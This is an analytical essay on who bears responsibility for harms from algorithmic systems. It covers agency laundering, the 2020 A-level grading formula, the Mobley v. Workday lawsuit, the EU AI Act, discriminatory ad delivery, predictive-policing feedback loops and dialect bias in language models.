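Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet helps cause a death but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues accuse Northpointe of using mathematics as a scapegoat, because the company answered ProPublica by pointing out that definitions of fairness conflict. Northpointe's point is valid when base rates differ, but it doesn't explain why the company preferred one definition.

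Fairness research is a counterexample to the worry about scapegoats. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have treated discriminatory models as buggy, or as an unavoidable result of machine learning. Instead, they came to expect developers to find and reduce disparities, which made both excuses harder to use. Critics who say the field protects designers need to account for this, because researchers weakened the designers' defences by studying the system. But computer scientists have mostly blamed the training data, and Zajko warns that this can also deflect responsibility.

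### Agency laundering

Nissenbaum's barriers can arise without anyone intending them, but *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes something closer to misconduct. Its opening example is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject but would rather not face the colleagues who teach it. She gives the decision to a committee of people she knows will abolish it, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. She has laundered her agency much as a criminal launders money, by mixing what she did with something that looks respectable.

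A computer system can take the committee's place. Houston's school district dismissed teachers partly on the basis of EVAAS, a program that uses pupils' test results to score their teachers. Rubel and colleagues think the district met all five of their conditions for agency laundering:

1. The district was responsible for hiring and firing teachers.
2. It gave EVAAS a part in those decisions.
3. It vouched for the program by saying that EVAAS reliably measured pupils' progress.
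4. This obscured the district's own part in the dismissals, which was to fire people over scores they had little control over.
5. As a result, the district never properly explained why the teachers had lost their jobs.

Even if the district's defence was true, it was irrelevant, because a pupil's progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores.

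The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. If the head of department had sincerely wanted her colleagues to decide, she would only have had to explain why she set up a committee. Rubel and colleagues apply this condition to two practices at the ride-hailing company Uber. They see no laundering when the app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal, because Uber is openly encouraging them to work. But Uber also tells drivers that higher "surge" fares are likely at a certain time and place, and so many drivers may then turn up that the surge disappears. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues call this laundering, because Uber designed the payments and invited the drivers.

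Kalanick blamed a market and the head of department blamed a committee, so people can launder their agency without blaming an algorithm. This weakens the idea that technology has a special power to hide who made a decision. An organisation that couldn't blame its software might well blame something else.

Rubel and colleagues think a court avoided laundering in one case involving COMPAS. When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis, he mentioned Loomis's COMPAS scores but also gave independent reasons based on Loomis's conduct. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence but barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judge Babler had done roughly that with Paul Zilly's score. As Rubel and colleagues admit, the judge in Loomis's case might have reached his conclusion from the score and found the other reasons afterwards, and requiring judges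 to give reasons wouldn't reveal this.

They also leave open whether someone can launder agency by accident. If laundering requires intent, investigators need evidence of motive, which is hard to get from a company that sincerely believed its model was neutral. If it doesn't, the term may cover almost any organisation that explains an automated decision badly, and it becomes a much milder accusation.

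Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that a system which keeps learning can behave in ways neither its makers nor its users could predict, leaving a "responsibility gap". One of his examples is an AI toy that knocks over a child. Rubel and colleagues reply that the manufacturer is still answerable for selling the toy without testing whether it could do this. They add that a manufacturer could launder its agency just by claiming there was a gap.

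### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish noticed that people sometimes blame a human operator for a system's failure, even though the operator had little control over what happened. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

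In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee sitting behind the wheel. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Vasquez was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been watching a video on her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and Uber had designed a job in which someone had to watch a car drive itself for hours and react within seconds.

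Cooper and colleagues describe the same tactic as treating "the human user as scapegoat", and cite Tesla's responses to accidents involving its Autopilot feature. Companies can also use it with systems that allocate goods. Optum defended its care-management tool by pointing to the doctors' role, though doctors had not chosen to have the tool predict costs.

Because of moral crumple zones, naming a human is not enough to correct technodeterminism. A report that "the judge jailed her" or "the doctor overlooked him" names a person who acted, but may still leave out the people who designed the score and paid for it. Blaming a person who had too little time or training to make good decisions is no more informative than blaming the software. Rubel and colleagues cite Ben Wagner's observation that organisations sometimes put the people supposedly supervising a system in this position.

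### What people do in experiments

These mechanisms are all plausible and have real examples, but examples don't show how people usually assign blame. The best-known evidence that algorithms protect companies from being held responsible, as critics claim, comes from Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023). They told participants about a company that had discriminated against women in hiring, and varied whether a person or an algorithm had done it. They ran versions of the experiment with people recruited online, a roughly representative sample, and technology workers. When an algorithm had discriminated, participants felt less outrage and were less inclined to hold the company responsible.

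Bigman and colleagues attribute the weaker outrage to people not thinking of algorithms as prejudiced. If that's right, the weaker outrage isn't necessarily a mistake. A manager who turns women away because he dislikes them has arguably done something worse than a company that failed to notice its software was biased against women. The result would be more troubling if people were also less outraged at companies that knew about the bias and kept using the software.

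People also seem to react less strongly to a decision against them when AI, rather than a human, made it. In the experiments in *For Me or Against Me?*, participants reacted less negatively to unfavourable decisions by AI and thought they were fairer. The decisions did not necessarily involve discrimination, but an employer could benefit from this reaction even if nobody consciously blamed its software, because fewer rejected applicants would complain.

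Other experiments suggest that people readily blame the humans behind a system. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies in which a total of 1,153 participants judged harm done by AI systems. When the harm was also discriminatory, participants blamed the system's developer and user more, but they did not blame the AI more. The system's ability to explain its decisions did not affect how much they blamed anyone. The researchers worry that people underreact to algorithmic discrimination, partly because they don't condemn the AI for it. That worry seems misplaced, because software can't apologise or pay compensation, and participants did hold the discrimination against the people who could.

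These results are compatible with Bigman and colleagues' because the comparisons differ. Bigman and colleagues compared discrimination by an algorithm with discrimination by a person, whereas every harm that participants judged in *Blaming Humans and Machines* involved an AI system. People may therefore blame a company more when its software discriminates than when its software makes another harmful mistake, but less than they would if a manager had discriminated.

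People can also be blamed more for using AI. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. They judged someone who had produced something harmful or beneficial with an ordinary language model, with one fine-tuned on that person's earlier work, or with no AI. British participants blamed people who had used either model more than people who had used none. The type of model mostly had no significant effect on how much participants blamed its user for a harmful result, with a partial exception in China.

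None of these experiments isolates the effect of wording, which is what the charge of technodeterminism is mainly about. Epstein, Levine and colleagues come much closer in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). After Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000, the researchers asked who people thought deserved the credit. They found that people who saw the AI as more human-like gave it more responsibility. They then changed how human-like it seemed by describing it as either a tool or an agent. When it was described as an agent, participants gave less responsibility to the artist who had used it and more to the technologist who had developed it.

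The critics are right that wording can move responsibility from one person to another, but in this experiment the wording they object to moved it towards a designer. If readers treated risk scores the same way, reading "the algorithm decided" would lead them to blame the Broward sheriff's office less and Northpointe more. That is a guess, since people may well judge a bail decision differently from a painting. Still, the result counts against the view that treating a system as an actor always protects the people who built it.

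### The 2020 A-level grades

Unlike participants in an experiment, a government in the middle of a scandal has a stake in who is held responsible. A-levels are the exams that many English students take at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. In March 2020, Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. He then directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to make sure as far as possible that grades followed a similar distribution to previous years. This aim was defensible because teachers tend to be generous when they predict grades, so uncorrected predictions would have given students in 2020 an advantage over those a year older or younger.

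For each subject, schools sent in the grade that teachers thought each student would have got, along with a ranking of the students from best to worst. In larger classes, Ofqual used the ranking but not the grades. It calculated the share of a school's students who should get a particular grade as follows:

P = (1 − r) × C + r × (C + q − p)

Ofqual's formula starts from the school's past results in a subject and adjusts them if the 2020 class looks stronger or weaker than previous classes. It simplifies to C + r × (q − p), where C is the share of the school's students who got a given grade in the subject over the previous three years. Ofqual used national data and students' earlier exam results to predict the share of the 2020 class that would get that grade (q), and made the same prediction for the school's previous classes (p). The remaining term, r, is the proportion of the 2020 class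 whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

In a simplified example that ignores the higher A* grade, 10 per cent of a school's history students used to get an A. National data predict 14 per cent for the new class and 11 per cent for the previous ones, and Ofqual has earlier results for 90 per cent of the new class. The formula gives 10 + 0.9 × (14 − 11), or 12.7 per cent, which is about four students in a class of 30. The student whom the teachers ranked fifth gets a B, however good her work was, because of how older students at her school did.

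The formula was unreliable for small classes, where one or two unusual students could greatly change the past shares. Ofqual therefore used only the teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer, and gave those grades some weight for classes of up to about 15. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that generous teacher grades counted for more at schools with small classes, many of which were private. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by about 2 points at comprehensives, though some of that difference may have had other causes.

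When students got their results on 13 August, 39 per cent of the grades were lower than those their teachers had submitted. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested outside the education department, some chanting against the algorithm and some demanding Williamson's resignation. On 17 August, the government let students have their teachers' grade whenever it was higher. About 38 per cent of grades ended up at A or above, up from about 25 per cent in 2019, the kind of jump Williamson had wanted to prevent.

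On 26 August, Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Ofqual's formula had kept the national distribution fairly close to previous years, as Williamson had directed, but the word "mutant" suggests that it had turned into something nobody asked for, as later headlines about "rogue" models do. Ministers needed to explain why they thought a stable distribution justified the harm to individual students. Johnson, who had vouched for the results, instead blamed the formula, which fits Rubel and colleagues' definition of agency laundering rather well.

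It's less clear whom the phrase protected. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, had resigned the day before the speech. On the day of the speech, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior civil servant, would leave because Johnson wanted new leadership there. Williamson kept his job until September 2021. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told a committee of MPs that the regulator had first advised holding socially distanced exams, but that Williamson had chosen standardised teacher assessments instead.

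The officials faced heavier consequences than the minister who had set the aim, so the case partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, although Ofqual's leaders had chosen the formula and bore some responsibility. The words "mutant algorithm" probably had little effect on the outcome. Collier had left before Johnson used them, Williamson's direction to Ofqual was public, and prime ministers often keep ministers who have made serious mistakes. Williamson's political position explains why he kept his job at least as well as Johnson's wording does.

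### Can a software vendor be liable?

A court can't settle on blaming an algorithm, as people can, because software has no money and can't answer for itself. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) argues that public debate focuses too much on making algorithms transparent. She describes accountability as a social practice that needs someone who owes an explanation, a forum that can demand one, and penalties for an inadequate one. When Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, the company, its customers and its regulators all agreed that it owed an explanation. Johnson thinks no such agreement exists yet about algorithms. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* similarly separates everyday blame from the organised rules that institutions use to reward or punish conduct, and argues that such rules can achieve things blame can't.

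An American lawsuit has tested who must explain why a screening tool rejected someone. Derek Mobley, a black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

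Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* go ahead on the theory that Workday was such an agent (Lin, 2024). She reasoned that employers can't escape the law by handing a traditional task such as rejecting applicants to another company. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination and rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not find that Workday's software had rejected or discriminated against anyone.

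Judge Lin put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who went to a historically black college, and employers use it without knowing. The lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reviewing CVs. If she did, employers could hand decisions about hiring, firing and pay to outside programs, whose makers could ignore laws they would have to obey if they made the same decisions by hand.

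In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that neither change undermines Lin's theory, because the theory is based on the word "agent" in the law itself and on that word's ordinary legal meaning.

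An agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to their control. Control is the hardest part of this definition to apply to Workday, because employers can't see the rules its software uses to score people. Chang replies that employers still have the right to control the software, since they can switch off features, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or cancel the contract. He would not extend liability to a company that only stores applications without scoring them.

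Workday's defence partly supports Chang. A spokesperson told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". The more control employers keep, the easier it is to show that a vendor works under their direction. But if they never handed over any part of the decision, the theory fails for another reason, because Workday was not doing their job for them.

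The case grew in May 2025, when Lin provisionally allowed people to join a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. According to Chang, Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026, Workday argued that the age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as HR Dive reported, but Lin rejected the argument.

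The plaintiffs have had less success getting the company's records. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 order in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A vendor may thus know more than anyone about its software's disparities and be able to withhold that knowledge from the people suing it, which is a more concrete obstacle to accountability than sentences that make an algorithm their subject.

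In her latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs bring claims under California's employment discrimination law, even though some of them live outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she did so because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools from California. She therefore gave legal weight to where people built and ran the software, as well as to where an employer rejected an applicant. She also allowed one plaintiff's claim that the tools had screened her out because of asthma and a history of cancer. But she dismissed a race-based disparate-impact claim, and a claim that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the same procedures in its own hiring.

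No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In September, the plaintiffs asked to sue as a class, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, in which it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says that:

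- each employer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them
- there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened most of the people in the collective
- the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last point is weaker than it looks because most applicants for most jobs hear nothing or get a rejection, so people who joined the lawsuit because they kept failing would report much the same from every employer. To find out whether the features mattered, someone would have to compare how often similar applicants of different ages got through with the features on and off. According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday provided didn't include it. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

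The lawsuit complicates the critics' advice to look past the system to the people behind it. Mobley named a company from the start, but to prove the case against it, he and the other plaintiffs still have to show what its software did, whom it affected, and whether the result would have been different without it.

Legislators can also stop employers from blaming the system. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This leaves open what the vendor is liable for.

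### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility in advance between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most of those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and assign competent staff to supervise it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for it.

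If these rules applied to Workday, it would generally be the provider and its customers, the employers, would be deployers, so neither could claim that the other had all the duties. The Act would also have made the care-management tool's manufacturer mainly responsible for the choice of target, unlike the American rule on patient care tools. Even with the duties divided, a provider can still say that an employer ignored its instructions, and the employer can say that the instructions never mentioned the flaw. The Act also gives a rejected applicant no right to compensation from either.

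The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers and deployers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those whose AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, have until 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a European applicant who suspects that a screening tool treated her unfairly must rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection laws.

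## Harms that nobody chose: social structure, feedback and learned behaviour

Laws that divide duties between providers and deployers assume that one of them could have done something about a harm. Some writers doubt that this is always true, because they trace inequality to the structure of society, to feedback between systems and people, or to behaviour that a model learned but its developers did not intend. If they are right, critics who blame designers for every biased system will sometimes accuse the wrong people.

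A person can cause a harm, intend it, foresee it or be able to prevent it, and these arguments often confuse the four. Suppose a haulage manager buys software that finds the quickest routes, and it sends lorries past a primary school. She has helped to cause the danger, but she didn't intend it, because she only wanted quick deliveries. She may not have foreseen it on the first day, but she could after the school complained. She could also prevent it by telling the software to avoid that street. People usually blame someone for causing a harm only if she could have prevented it and either intended it or should have foreseen it. But even if the manager isn't to blame for the danger in the first week, she is still responsible for rerouting the lorries.

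### Injustice without a culprit

People who sue for discrimination in American courts have often had to identify someone at fault and show that this person's conduct directly caused the harm. In 1978 the legal scholar Alan Freeman objected that this requirement left the law unable to address unintended and widespread discrimination. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that work on unfair algorithms risks inheriting the same weakness, because people trace a biased result to the "blindspots" of particular designers or to who is on an engineering team. She thinks this reduces a system's faults to its makers' prejudices and ignores how technology itself helps to organise society.

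Hoffmann also criticizes people who blame the software. She argues that when they say bias "sneaks in" by accident, they have only replaced bad actors with "bad data" or "bad algorithms" and are still looking for a single faulty part. She is more interested in advantages that no such part explains. Even if a system wrongly flags two groups equally often, people with money and free time can contest the mistake more easily, and neither the model nor its developers gave them that advantage.

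The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the best-known account of this kind of injustice. Young (2005) argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that structural injustice exists when the combined actions of many people and institutions, mostly following accepted rules, threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundance. Her main example is clothing. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, who dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who used smaller factories, some of which passed work on to people at home. A factory owner near the bottom of such a chain can often say truthfully that competitors will undercut him if he raises wages.

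Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies Young's idea to an invented borrower called Mandy, a low-paid single mother. A technology company moves into her city and its well-paid staff drive up house prices. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and she applies for a bank loan. The company's algorithm allocates these loans, using a fairness metric adopted after public protests. Mandy gets the maximum amount but still can't afford the rent, and will probably end up deeper in debt. Kasirzadeh concludes that a fair distribution of loans has little moral significance if the causes of Mandy's situation stay the same.

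The example convincingly shows the limits of a fairness metric, but it is a poor example of an injustice for which nobody is to blame. Kasirzadeh herself calls the company's effect on living conditions the key cause, and a city council could have restricted evictions or built housing. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) replies that fairness metrics are supposed to capture structural injustice. But it uses the term only for what an analyst can evaluate with a decision-making system's own data, which would cover Mandy's loan but not her rent.

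Structural causes and designers' decisions can contribute to the same harm. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) describes AI bias in health care as a form of structural injustice, which arises when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. The American care-management tool fits this description well. Its makers did not create the poverty and distrust that kept many black patients' bills low, but they chose to have it predict bills. They did not intend the disparity and caused only part of it, but when they later tested a different target, they found that they could remove most of that part.

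Young adds a second kind of responsibility to deal with injustice that has no culprit. She keeps ordinary blame, which she calls the liability model, for people such as factory managers who break labour law. Under her "social connection model", everyone who contributes to an unjust process also shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. She also thinks this approach works better in practice, because people who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else.

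Kasirzadeh sets out four considerations that Young proposed for deciding who should do what: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. For bail in Broward County, legislators and the sheriff have the most power to change how courts use risk scores. Judges and vendors such as Northpointe have less power, but they are privileged compared with defendants and can more easily spend time and money on reform. Defendants have the strongest interest in change but little power. A civil rights group or an association of defence lawyers can organise people who would achieve little alone.

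People may neglect a responsibility that everyone shares, though. In her foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that, under Young's model, people could ignore the same duty year after year without ever becoming guilty. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises a related objection, that the model plays down Americans' culpability for voting to continue the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush. Kasirzadeh allows that people sometimes deserve blame for failing to take a forward-looking responsibility seriously. That seems right, including for designers. A vendor may be blameless when its score first interacts badly with poverty in some county, but not if it learns of the problem, could reduce it cheaply, and does nothing for five years.

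### Who sees a job ad

Structural arguments can be vague about how separate actions add up to a disparity. Researchers have tested one such process in online advertising. When Facebook has space to show a user an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to rank them:

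total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose two employers each bid $1 for a click and their ads have equal quality scores.

| User | Forestry job | Supermarket job | Ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | $1 × 3% = 3 cents | $1 × 2% = 2 cents | Forestry |
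| Priya | $1 × 2% = 2 cents | $1 × 3% = 3 cents | Supermarket |

If Meta makes these same predictions for all other men and women, no woman sees the forestry job ad, even though women are two-thirds as likely as men to click on it. The auction turns a modest difference in predicted interest into complete separation. Real auctions are less extreme because predictions differ from person to person and many more advertisers compete.

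The effect can still be very large. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran Facebook ads for eleven kinds of job with the same target audience, timing and bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent black for taxi jobs. The researchers had not asked for any of these audiences, though their results can't show how job ads in general are delivered.

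They found two causes. One was competition from other advertisers. When they ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience was more than 55 per cent male for the smallest budgets and less than 45 per cent male for the largest, which suggests that other advertisers were paying more to reach women. The other was Facebook's own prediction of who would be interested. To show this, they made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that users saw only a white square. Across the United States, the audience was about 60 per cent male for ads with the masculine pictures and about 45 per cent male for those with the feminine ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images itself.

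Users' behaviour can also contribute to these harms. Abebe and colleagues discuss Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that ads about arrest records appeared more often when people searched for first names common among African Americans. They think this probably happened because users clicked more often on ads suggesting that black people had criminal records. The advertiser wanted clicks and the platform wanted revenue, so this could happen without either holding an opinion about black people.

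An advertising platform can produce a racial or sexual disparity that no one intended and that, in the early years, perhaps no one foresaw. When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook in 2019, Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published such evidence the same year. From then on, Facebook could foresee the result and no longer had that excuse.

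Meta could also reduce the racial skew in who saw its ads. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, it built a system that measures the audience for each housing ad and adjusts bids to bring that audience closer to the mix of people who could have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of ads, one with the correction and one without. In all 18 tests for race, more than 10 per cent of the uncorrected ad's showings would have had to go to another racial group to match their estimate of that mix. With the correction, the figure was below 10 per cent in every test and below 5 per cent in 15 of them.

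Meta also says it uses the system for job and credit ads, where the settlement doesn't require it. Imana and colleagues tested this by running the same hair-product ad under different labels. When the ad was labelled as a housing ad, its audience was 43 to 44 per cent black. When it was labelled as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent with no correction. They tried only one ad on three audiences, but the result suggests that Meta corrected the skew most thoroughly where it was legally required to.

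On average, the correction reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82 per cent and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02 per cent. Meta could have avoided much of this by splitting each ad's budget between groups. When the researchers did so, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. *Into the Unknown* (2026) adds that budget splitting gives advertisers more control, and that limiting how they target ads doesn't stop skew caused by predicted relevance and competition.

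The settlement's measure is also a human choice with odd results. It counts how often Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it. If Meta showed a job ad once to each of a hundred men and a hundred times to one woman, the ad would count as balanced.

European regulators have since treated the skew as something Meta should have managed. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to stop it showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The institute found indirect discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, so it did not have to show that anyone at Meta wanted to exclude women. France's rights watchdog reached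 a similar conclusion that October, and Meta rejected it, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

The Dutch case drew on tests in which the campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed job ads selectively by gender. In October 2026 Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the women's rights organisation that brought the case, told Anadolu Ajansı, in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the group had used real job listings with gender-neutral pictures and wording. An advertiser who chose a manly photograph would share some of the responsibility, but these ads had no such photographs.

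### Police records that feed on themselves

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. It can produce a disparity even if it starts from almost equal records. Suppose North and South have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 11 offences in North and 10 in South. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the officers find two offences wherever they go:

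- On day 1 they go to North, and the records become 13 and 10.
- On day 2 they go to North again, and the records become 15 and 10.
- By the end of day 30, the records are 71 and 10.

Anyone who reads the records will now think that North has seven times as much crime as South. The officers recorded real offences, and the software ran as programmed.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a milder version in which the software sends patrols to districts in proportion to their recorded crime. They modelled the records as balls in an urn, with a different colour for each district. The colour drawn decides where the patrol goes, and each offence the officers find there adds another ball of that colour. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, the software eventually sends nearly every patrol there. The researchers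 found that this can be remedied by giving less weight to offences that officers discover in places they patrol heavily.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial predictive policing program, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police towards black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

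These are simulations, and the best field experiment was less alarming. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used data from a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared patrols directed by an algorithm with patrols directed by police analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. The result doesn't show that either method was fair, since the analysts may have shared the biases in the records, but it does suggest that the software added little to any existing bias, at least during the trial.

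Police can weaken the loop by using only victims' crime reports. But victims in some districts report crimes less often than victims in others, so the software can miss places that need more police, as Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova showed in a 2021 simulation based on survey data from Bogotá. Vendors and police chiefs therefore can't easily prevent every disparity. But they chose the records and the rule for sending patrols, and they have had a published correction for the runaway version of the loop since 2018.

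### One screening model, many employers

Several employers can also together produce a disparity that none produces alone. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified person who applies to all five has a 0.2⁵ chance of being rejected by all of them, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use the same model with the same settings, the chance is 2,000 in 10,000. Each employer is equally accurate in both cases, and none can see the difference in its own records.

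Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, connect this with what Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call "systemic exclusion", in which the same people lose out repeatedly. They borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and bars people outright instead of slightly lowering their chances. They think severe bottlenecks deserve urgent attention even if each decision is legitimate on its own. A conventional fairness test would miss the problem in the invented example because it covers only one employer at a time.

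Their argument is conceptual, but there is some evidence that different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, models that picked among them at random would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. An employer that switches vendors to avoid a rival's mistakes may therefore still make many of them.

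Systemic exclusion can happen without anyone intending it, and a single employer can neither see nor prevent it. But a large vendor such as Workday could in principle look for qualified people whom its tools mark down everywhere. As a partial remedy, a vendor could also use model multiplicity and give different employers different models of about equal accuracy. That would spread the mistakes around without reducing their number, and auditors would have more models to check.

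### Prejudice against dialects

Ad auctions and patrol software are at least designed for goals that someone wrote down, but large language models can also learn attitudes that appear in no specification. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. One version might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". They measured which adjectives, jobs and court verdicts each model associated with the speaker.

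The models linked African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English. When the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death for a murderer, they chose death for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second. No court sentences people this way, so these figures measure the models' disposition rather than harm to actual defendants.

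The researchers' most important result for developers was that training on human ratings had no clear effect on models' prejudice against African American English. The developers had presumably wanted to reduce racism, but the training only made it less visible, as the models gave much more favourable answers when asked about black people directly. Larger models also understood the dialect better and expressed less open prejudice, but their hidden prejudice was stronger.

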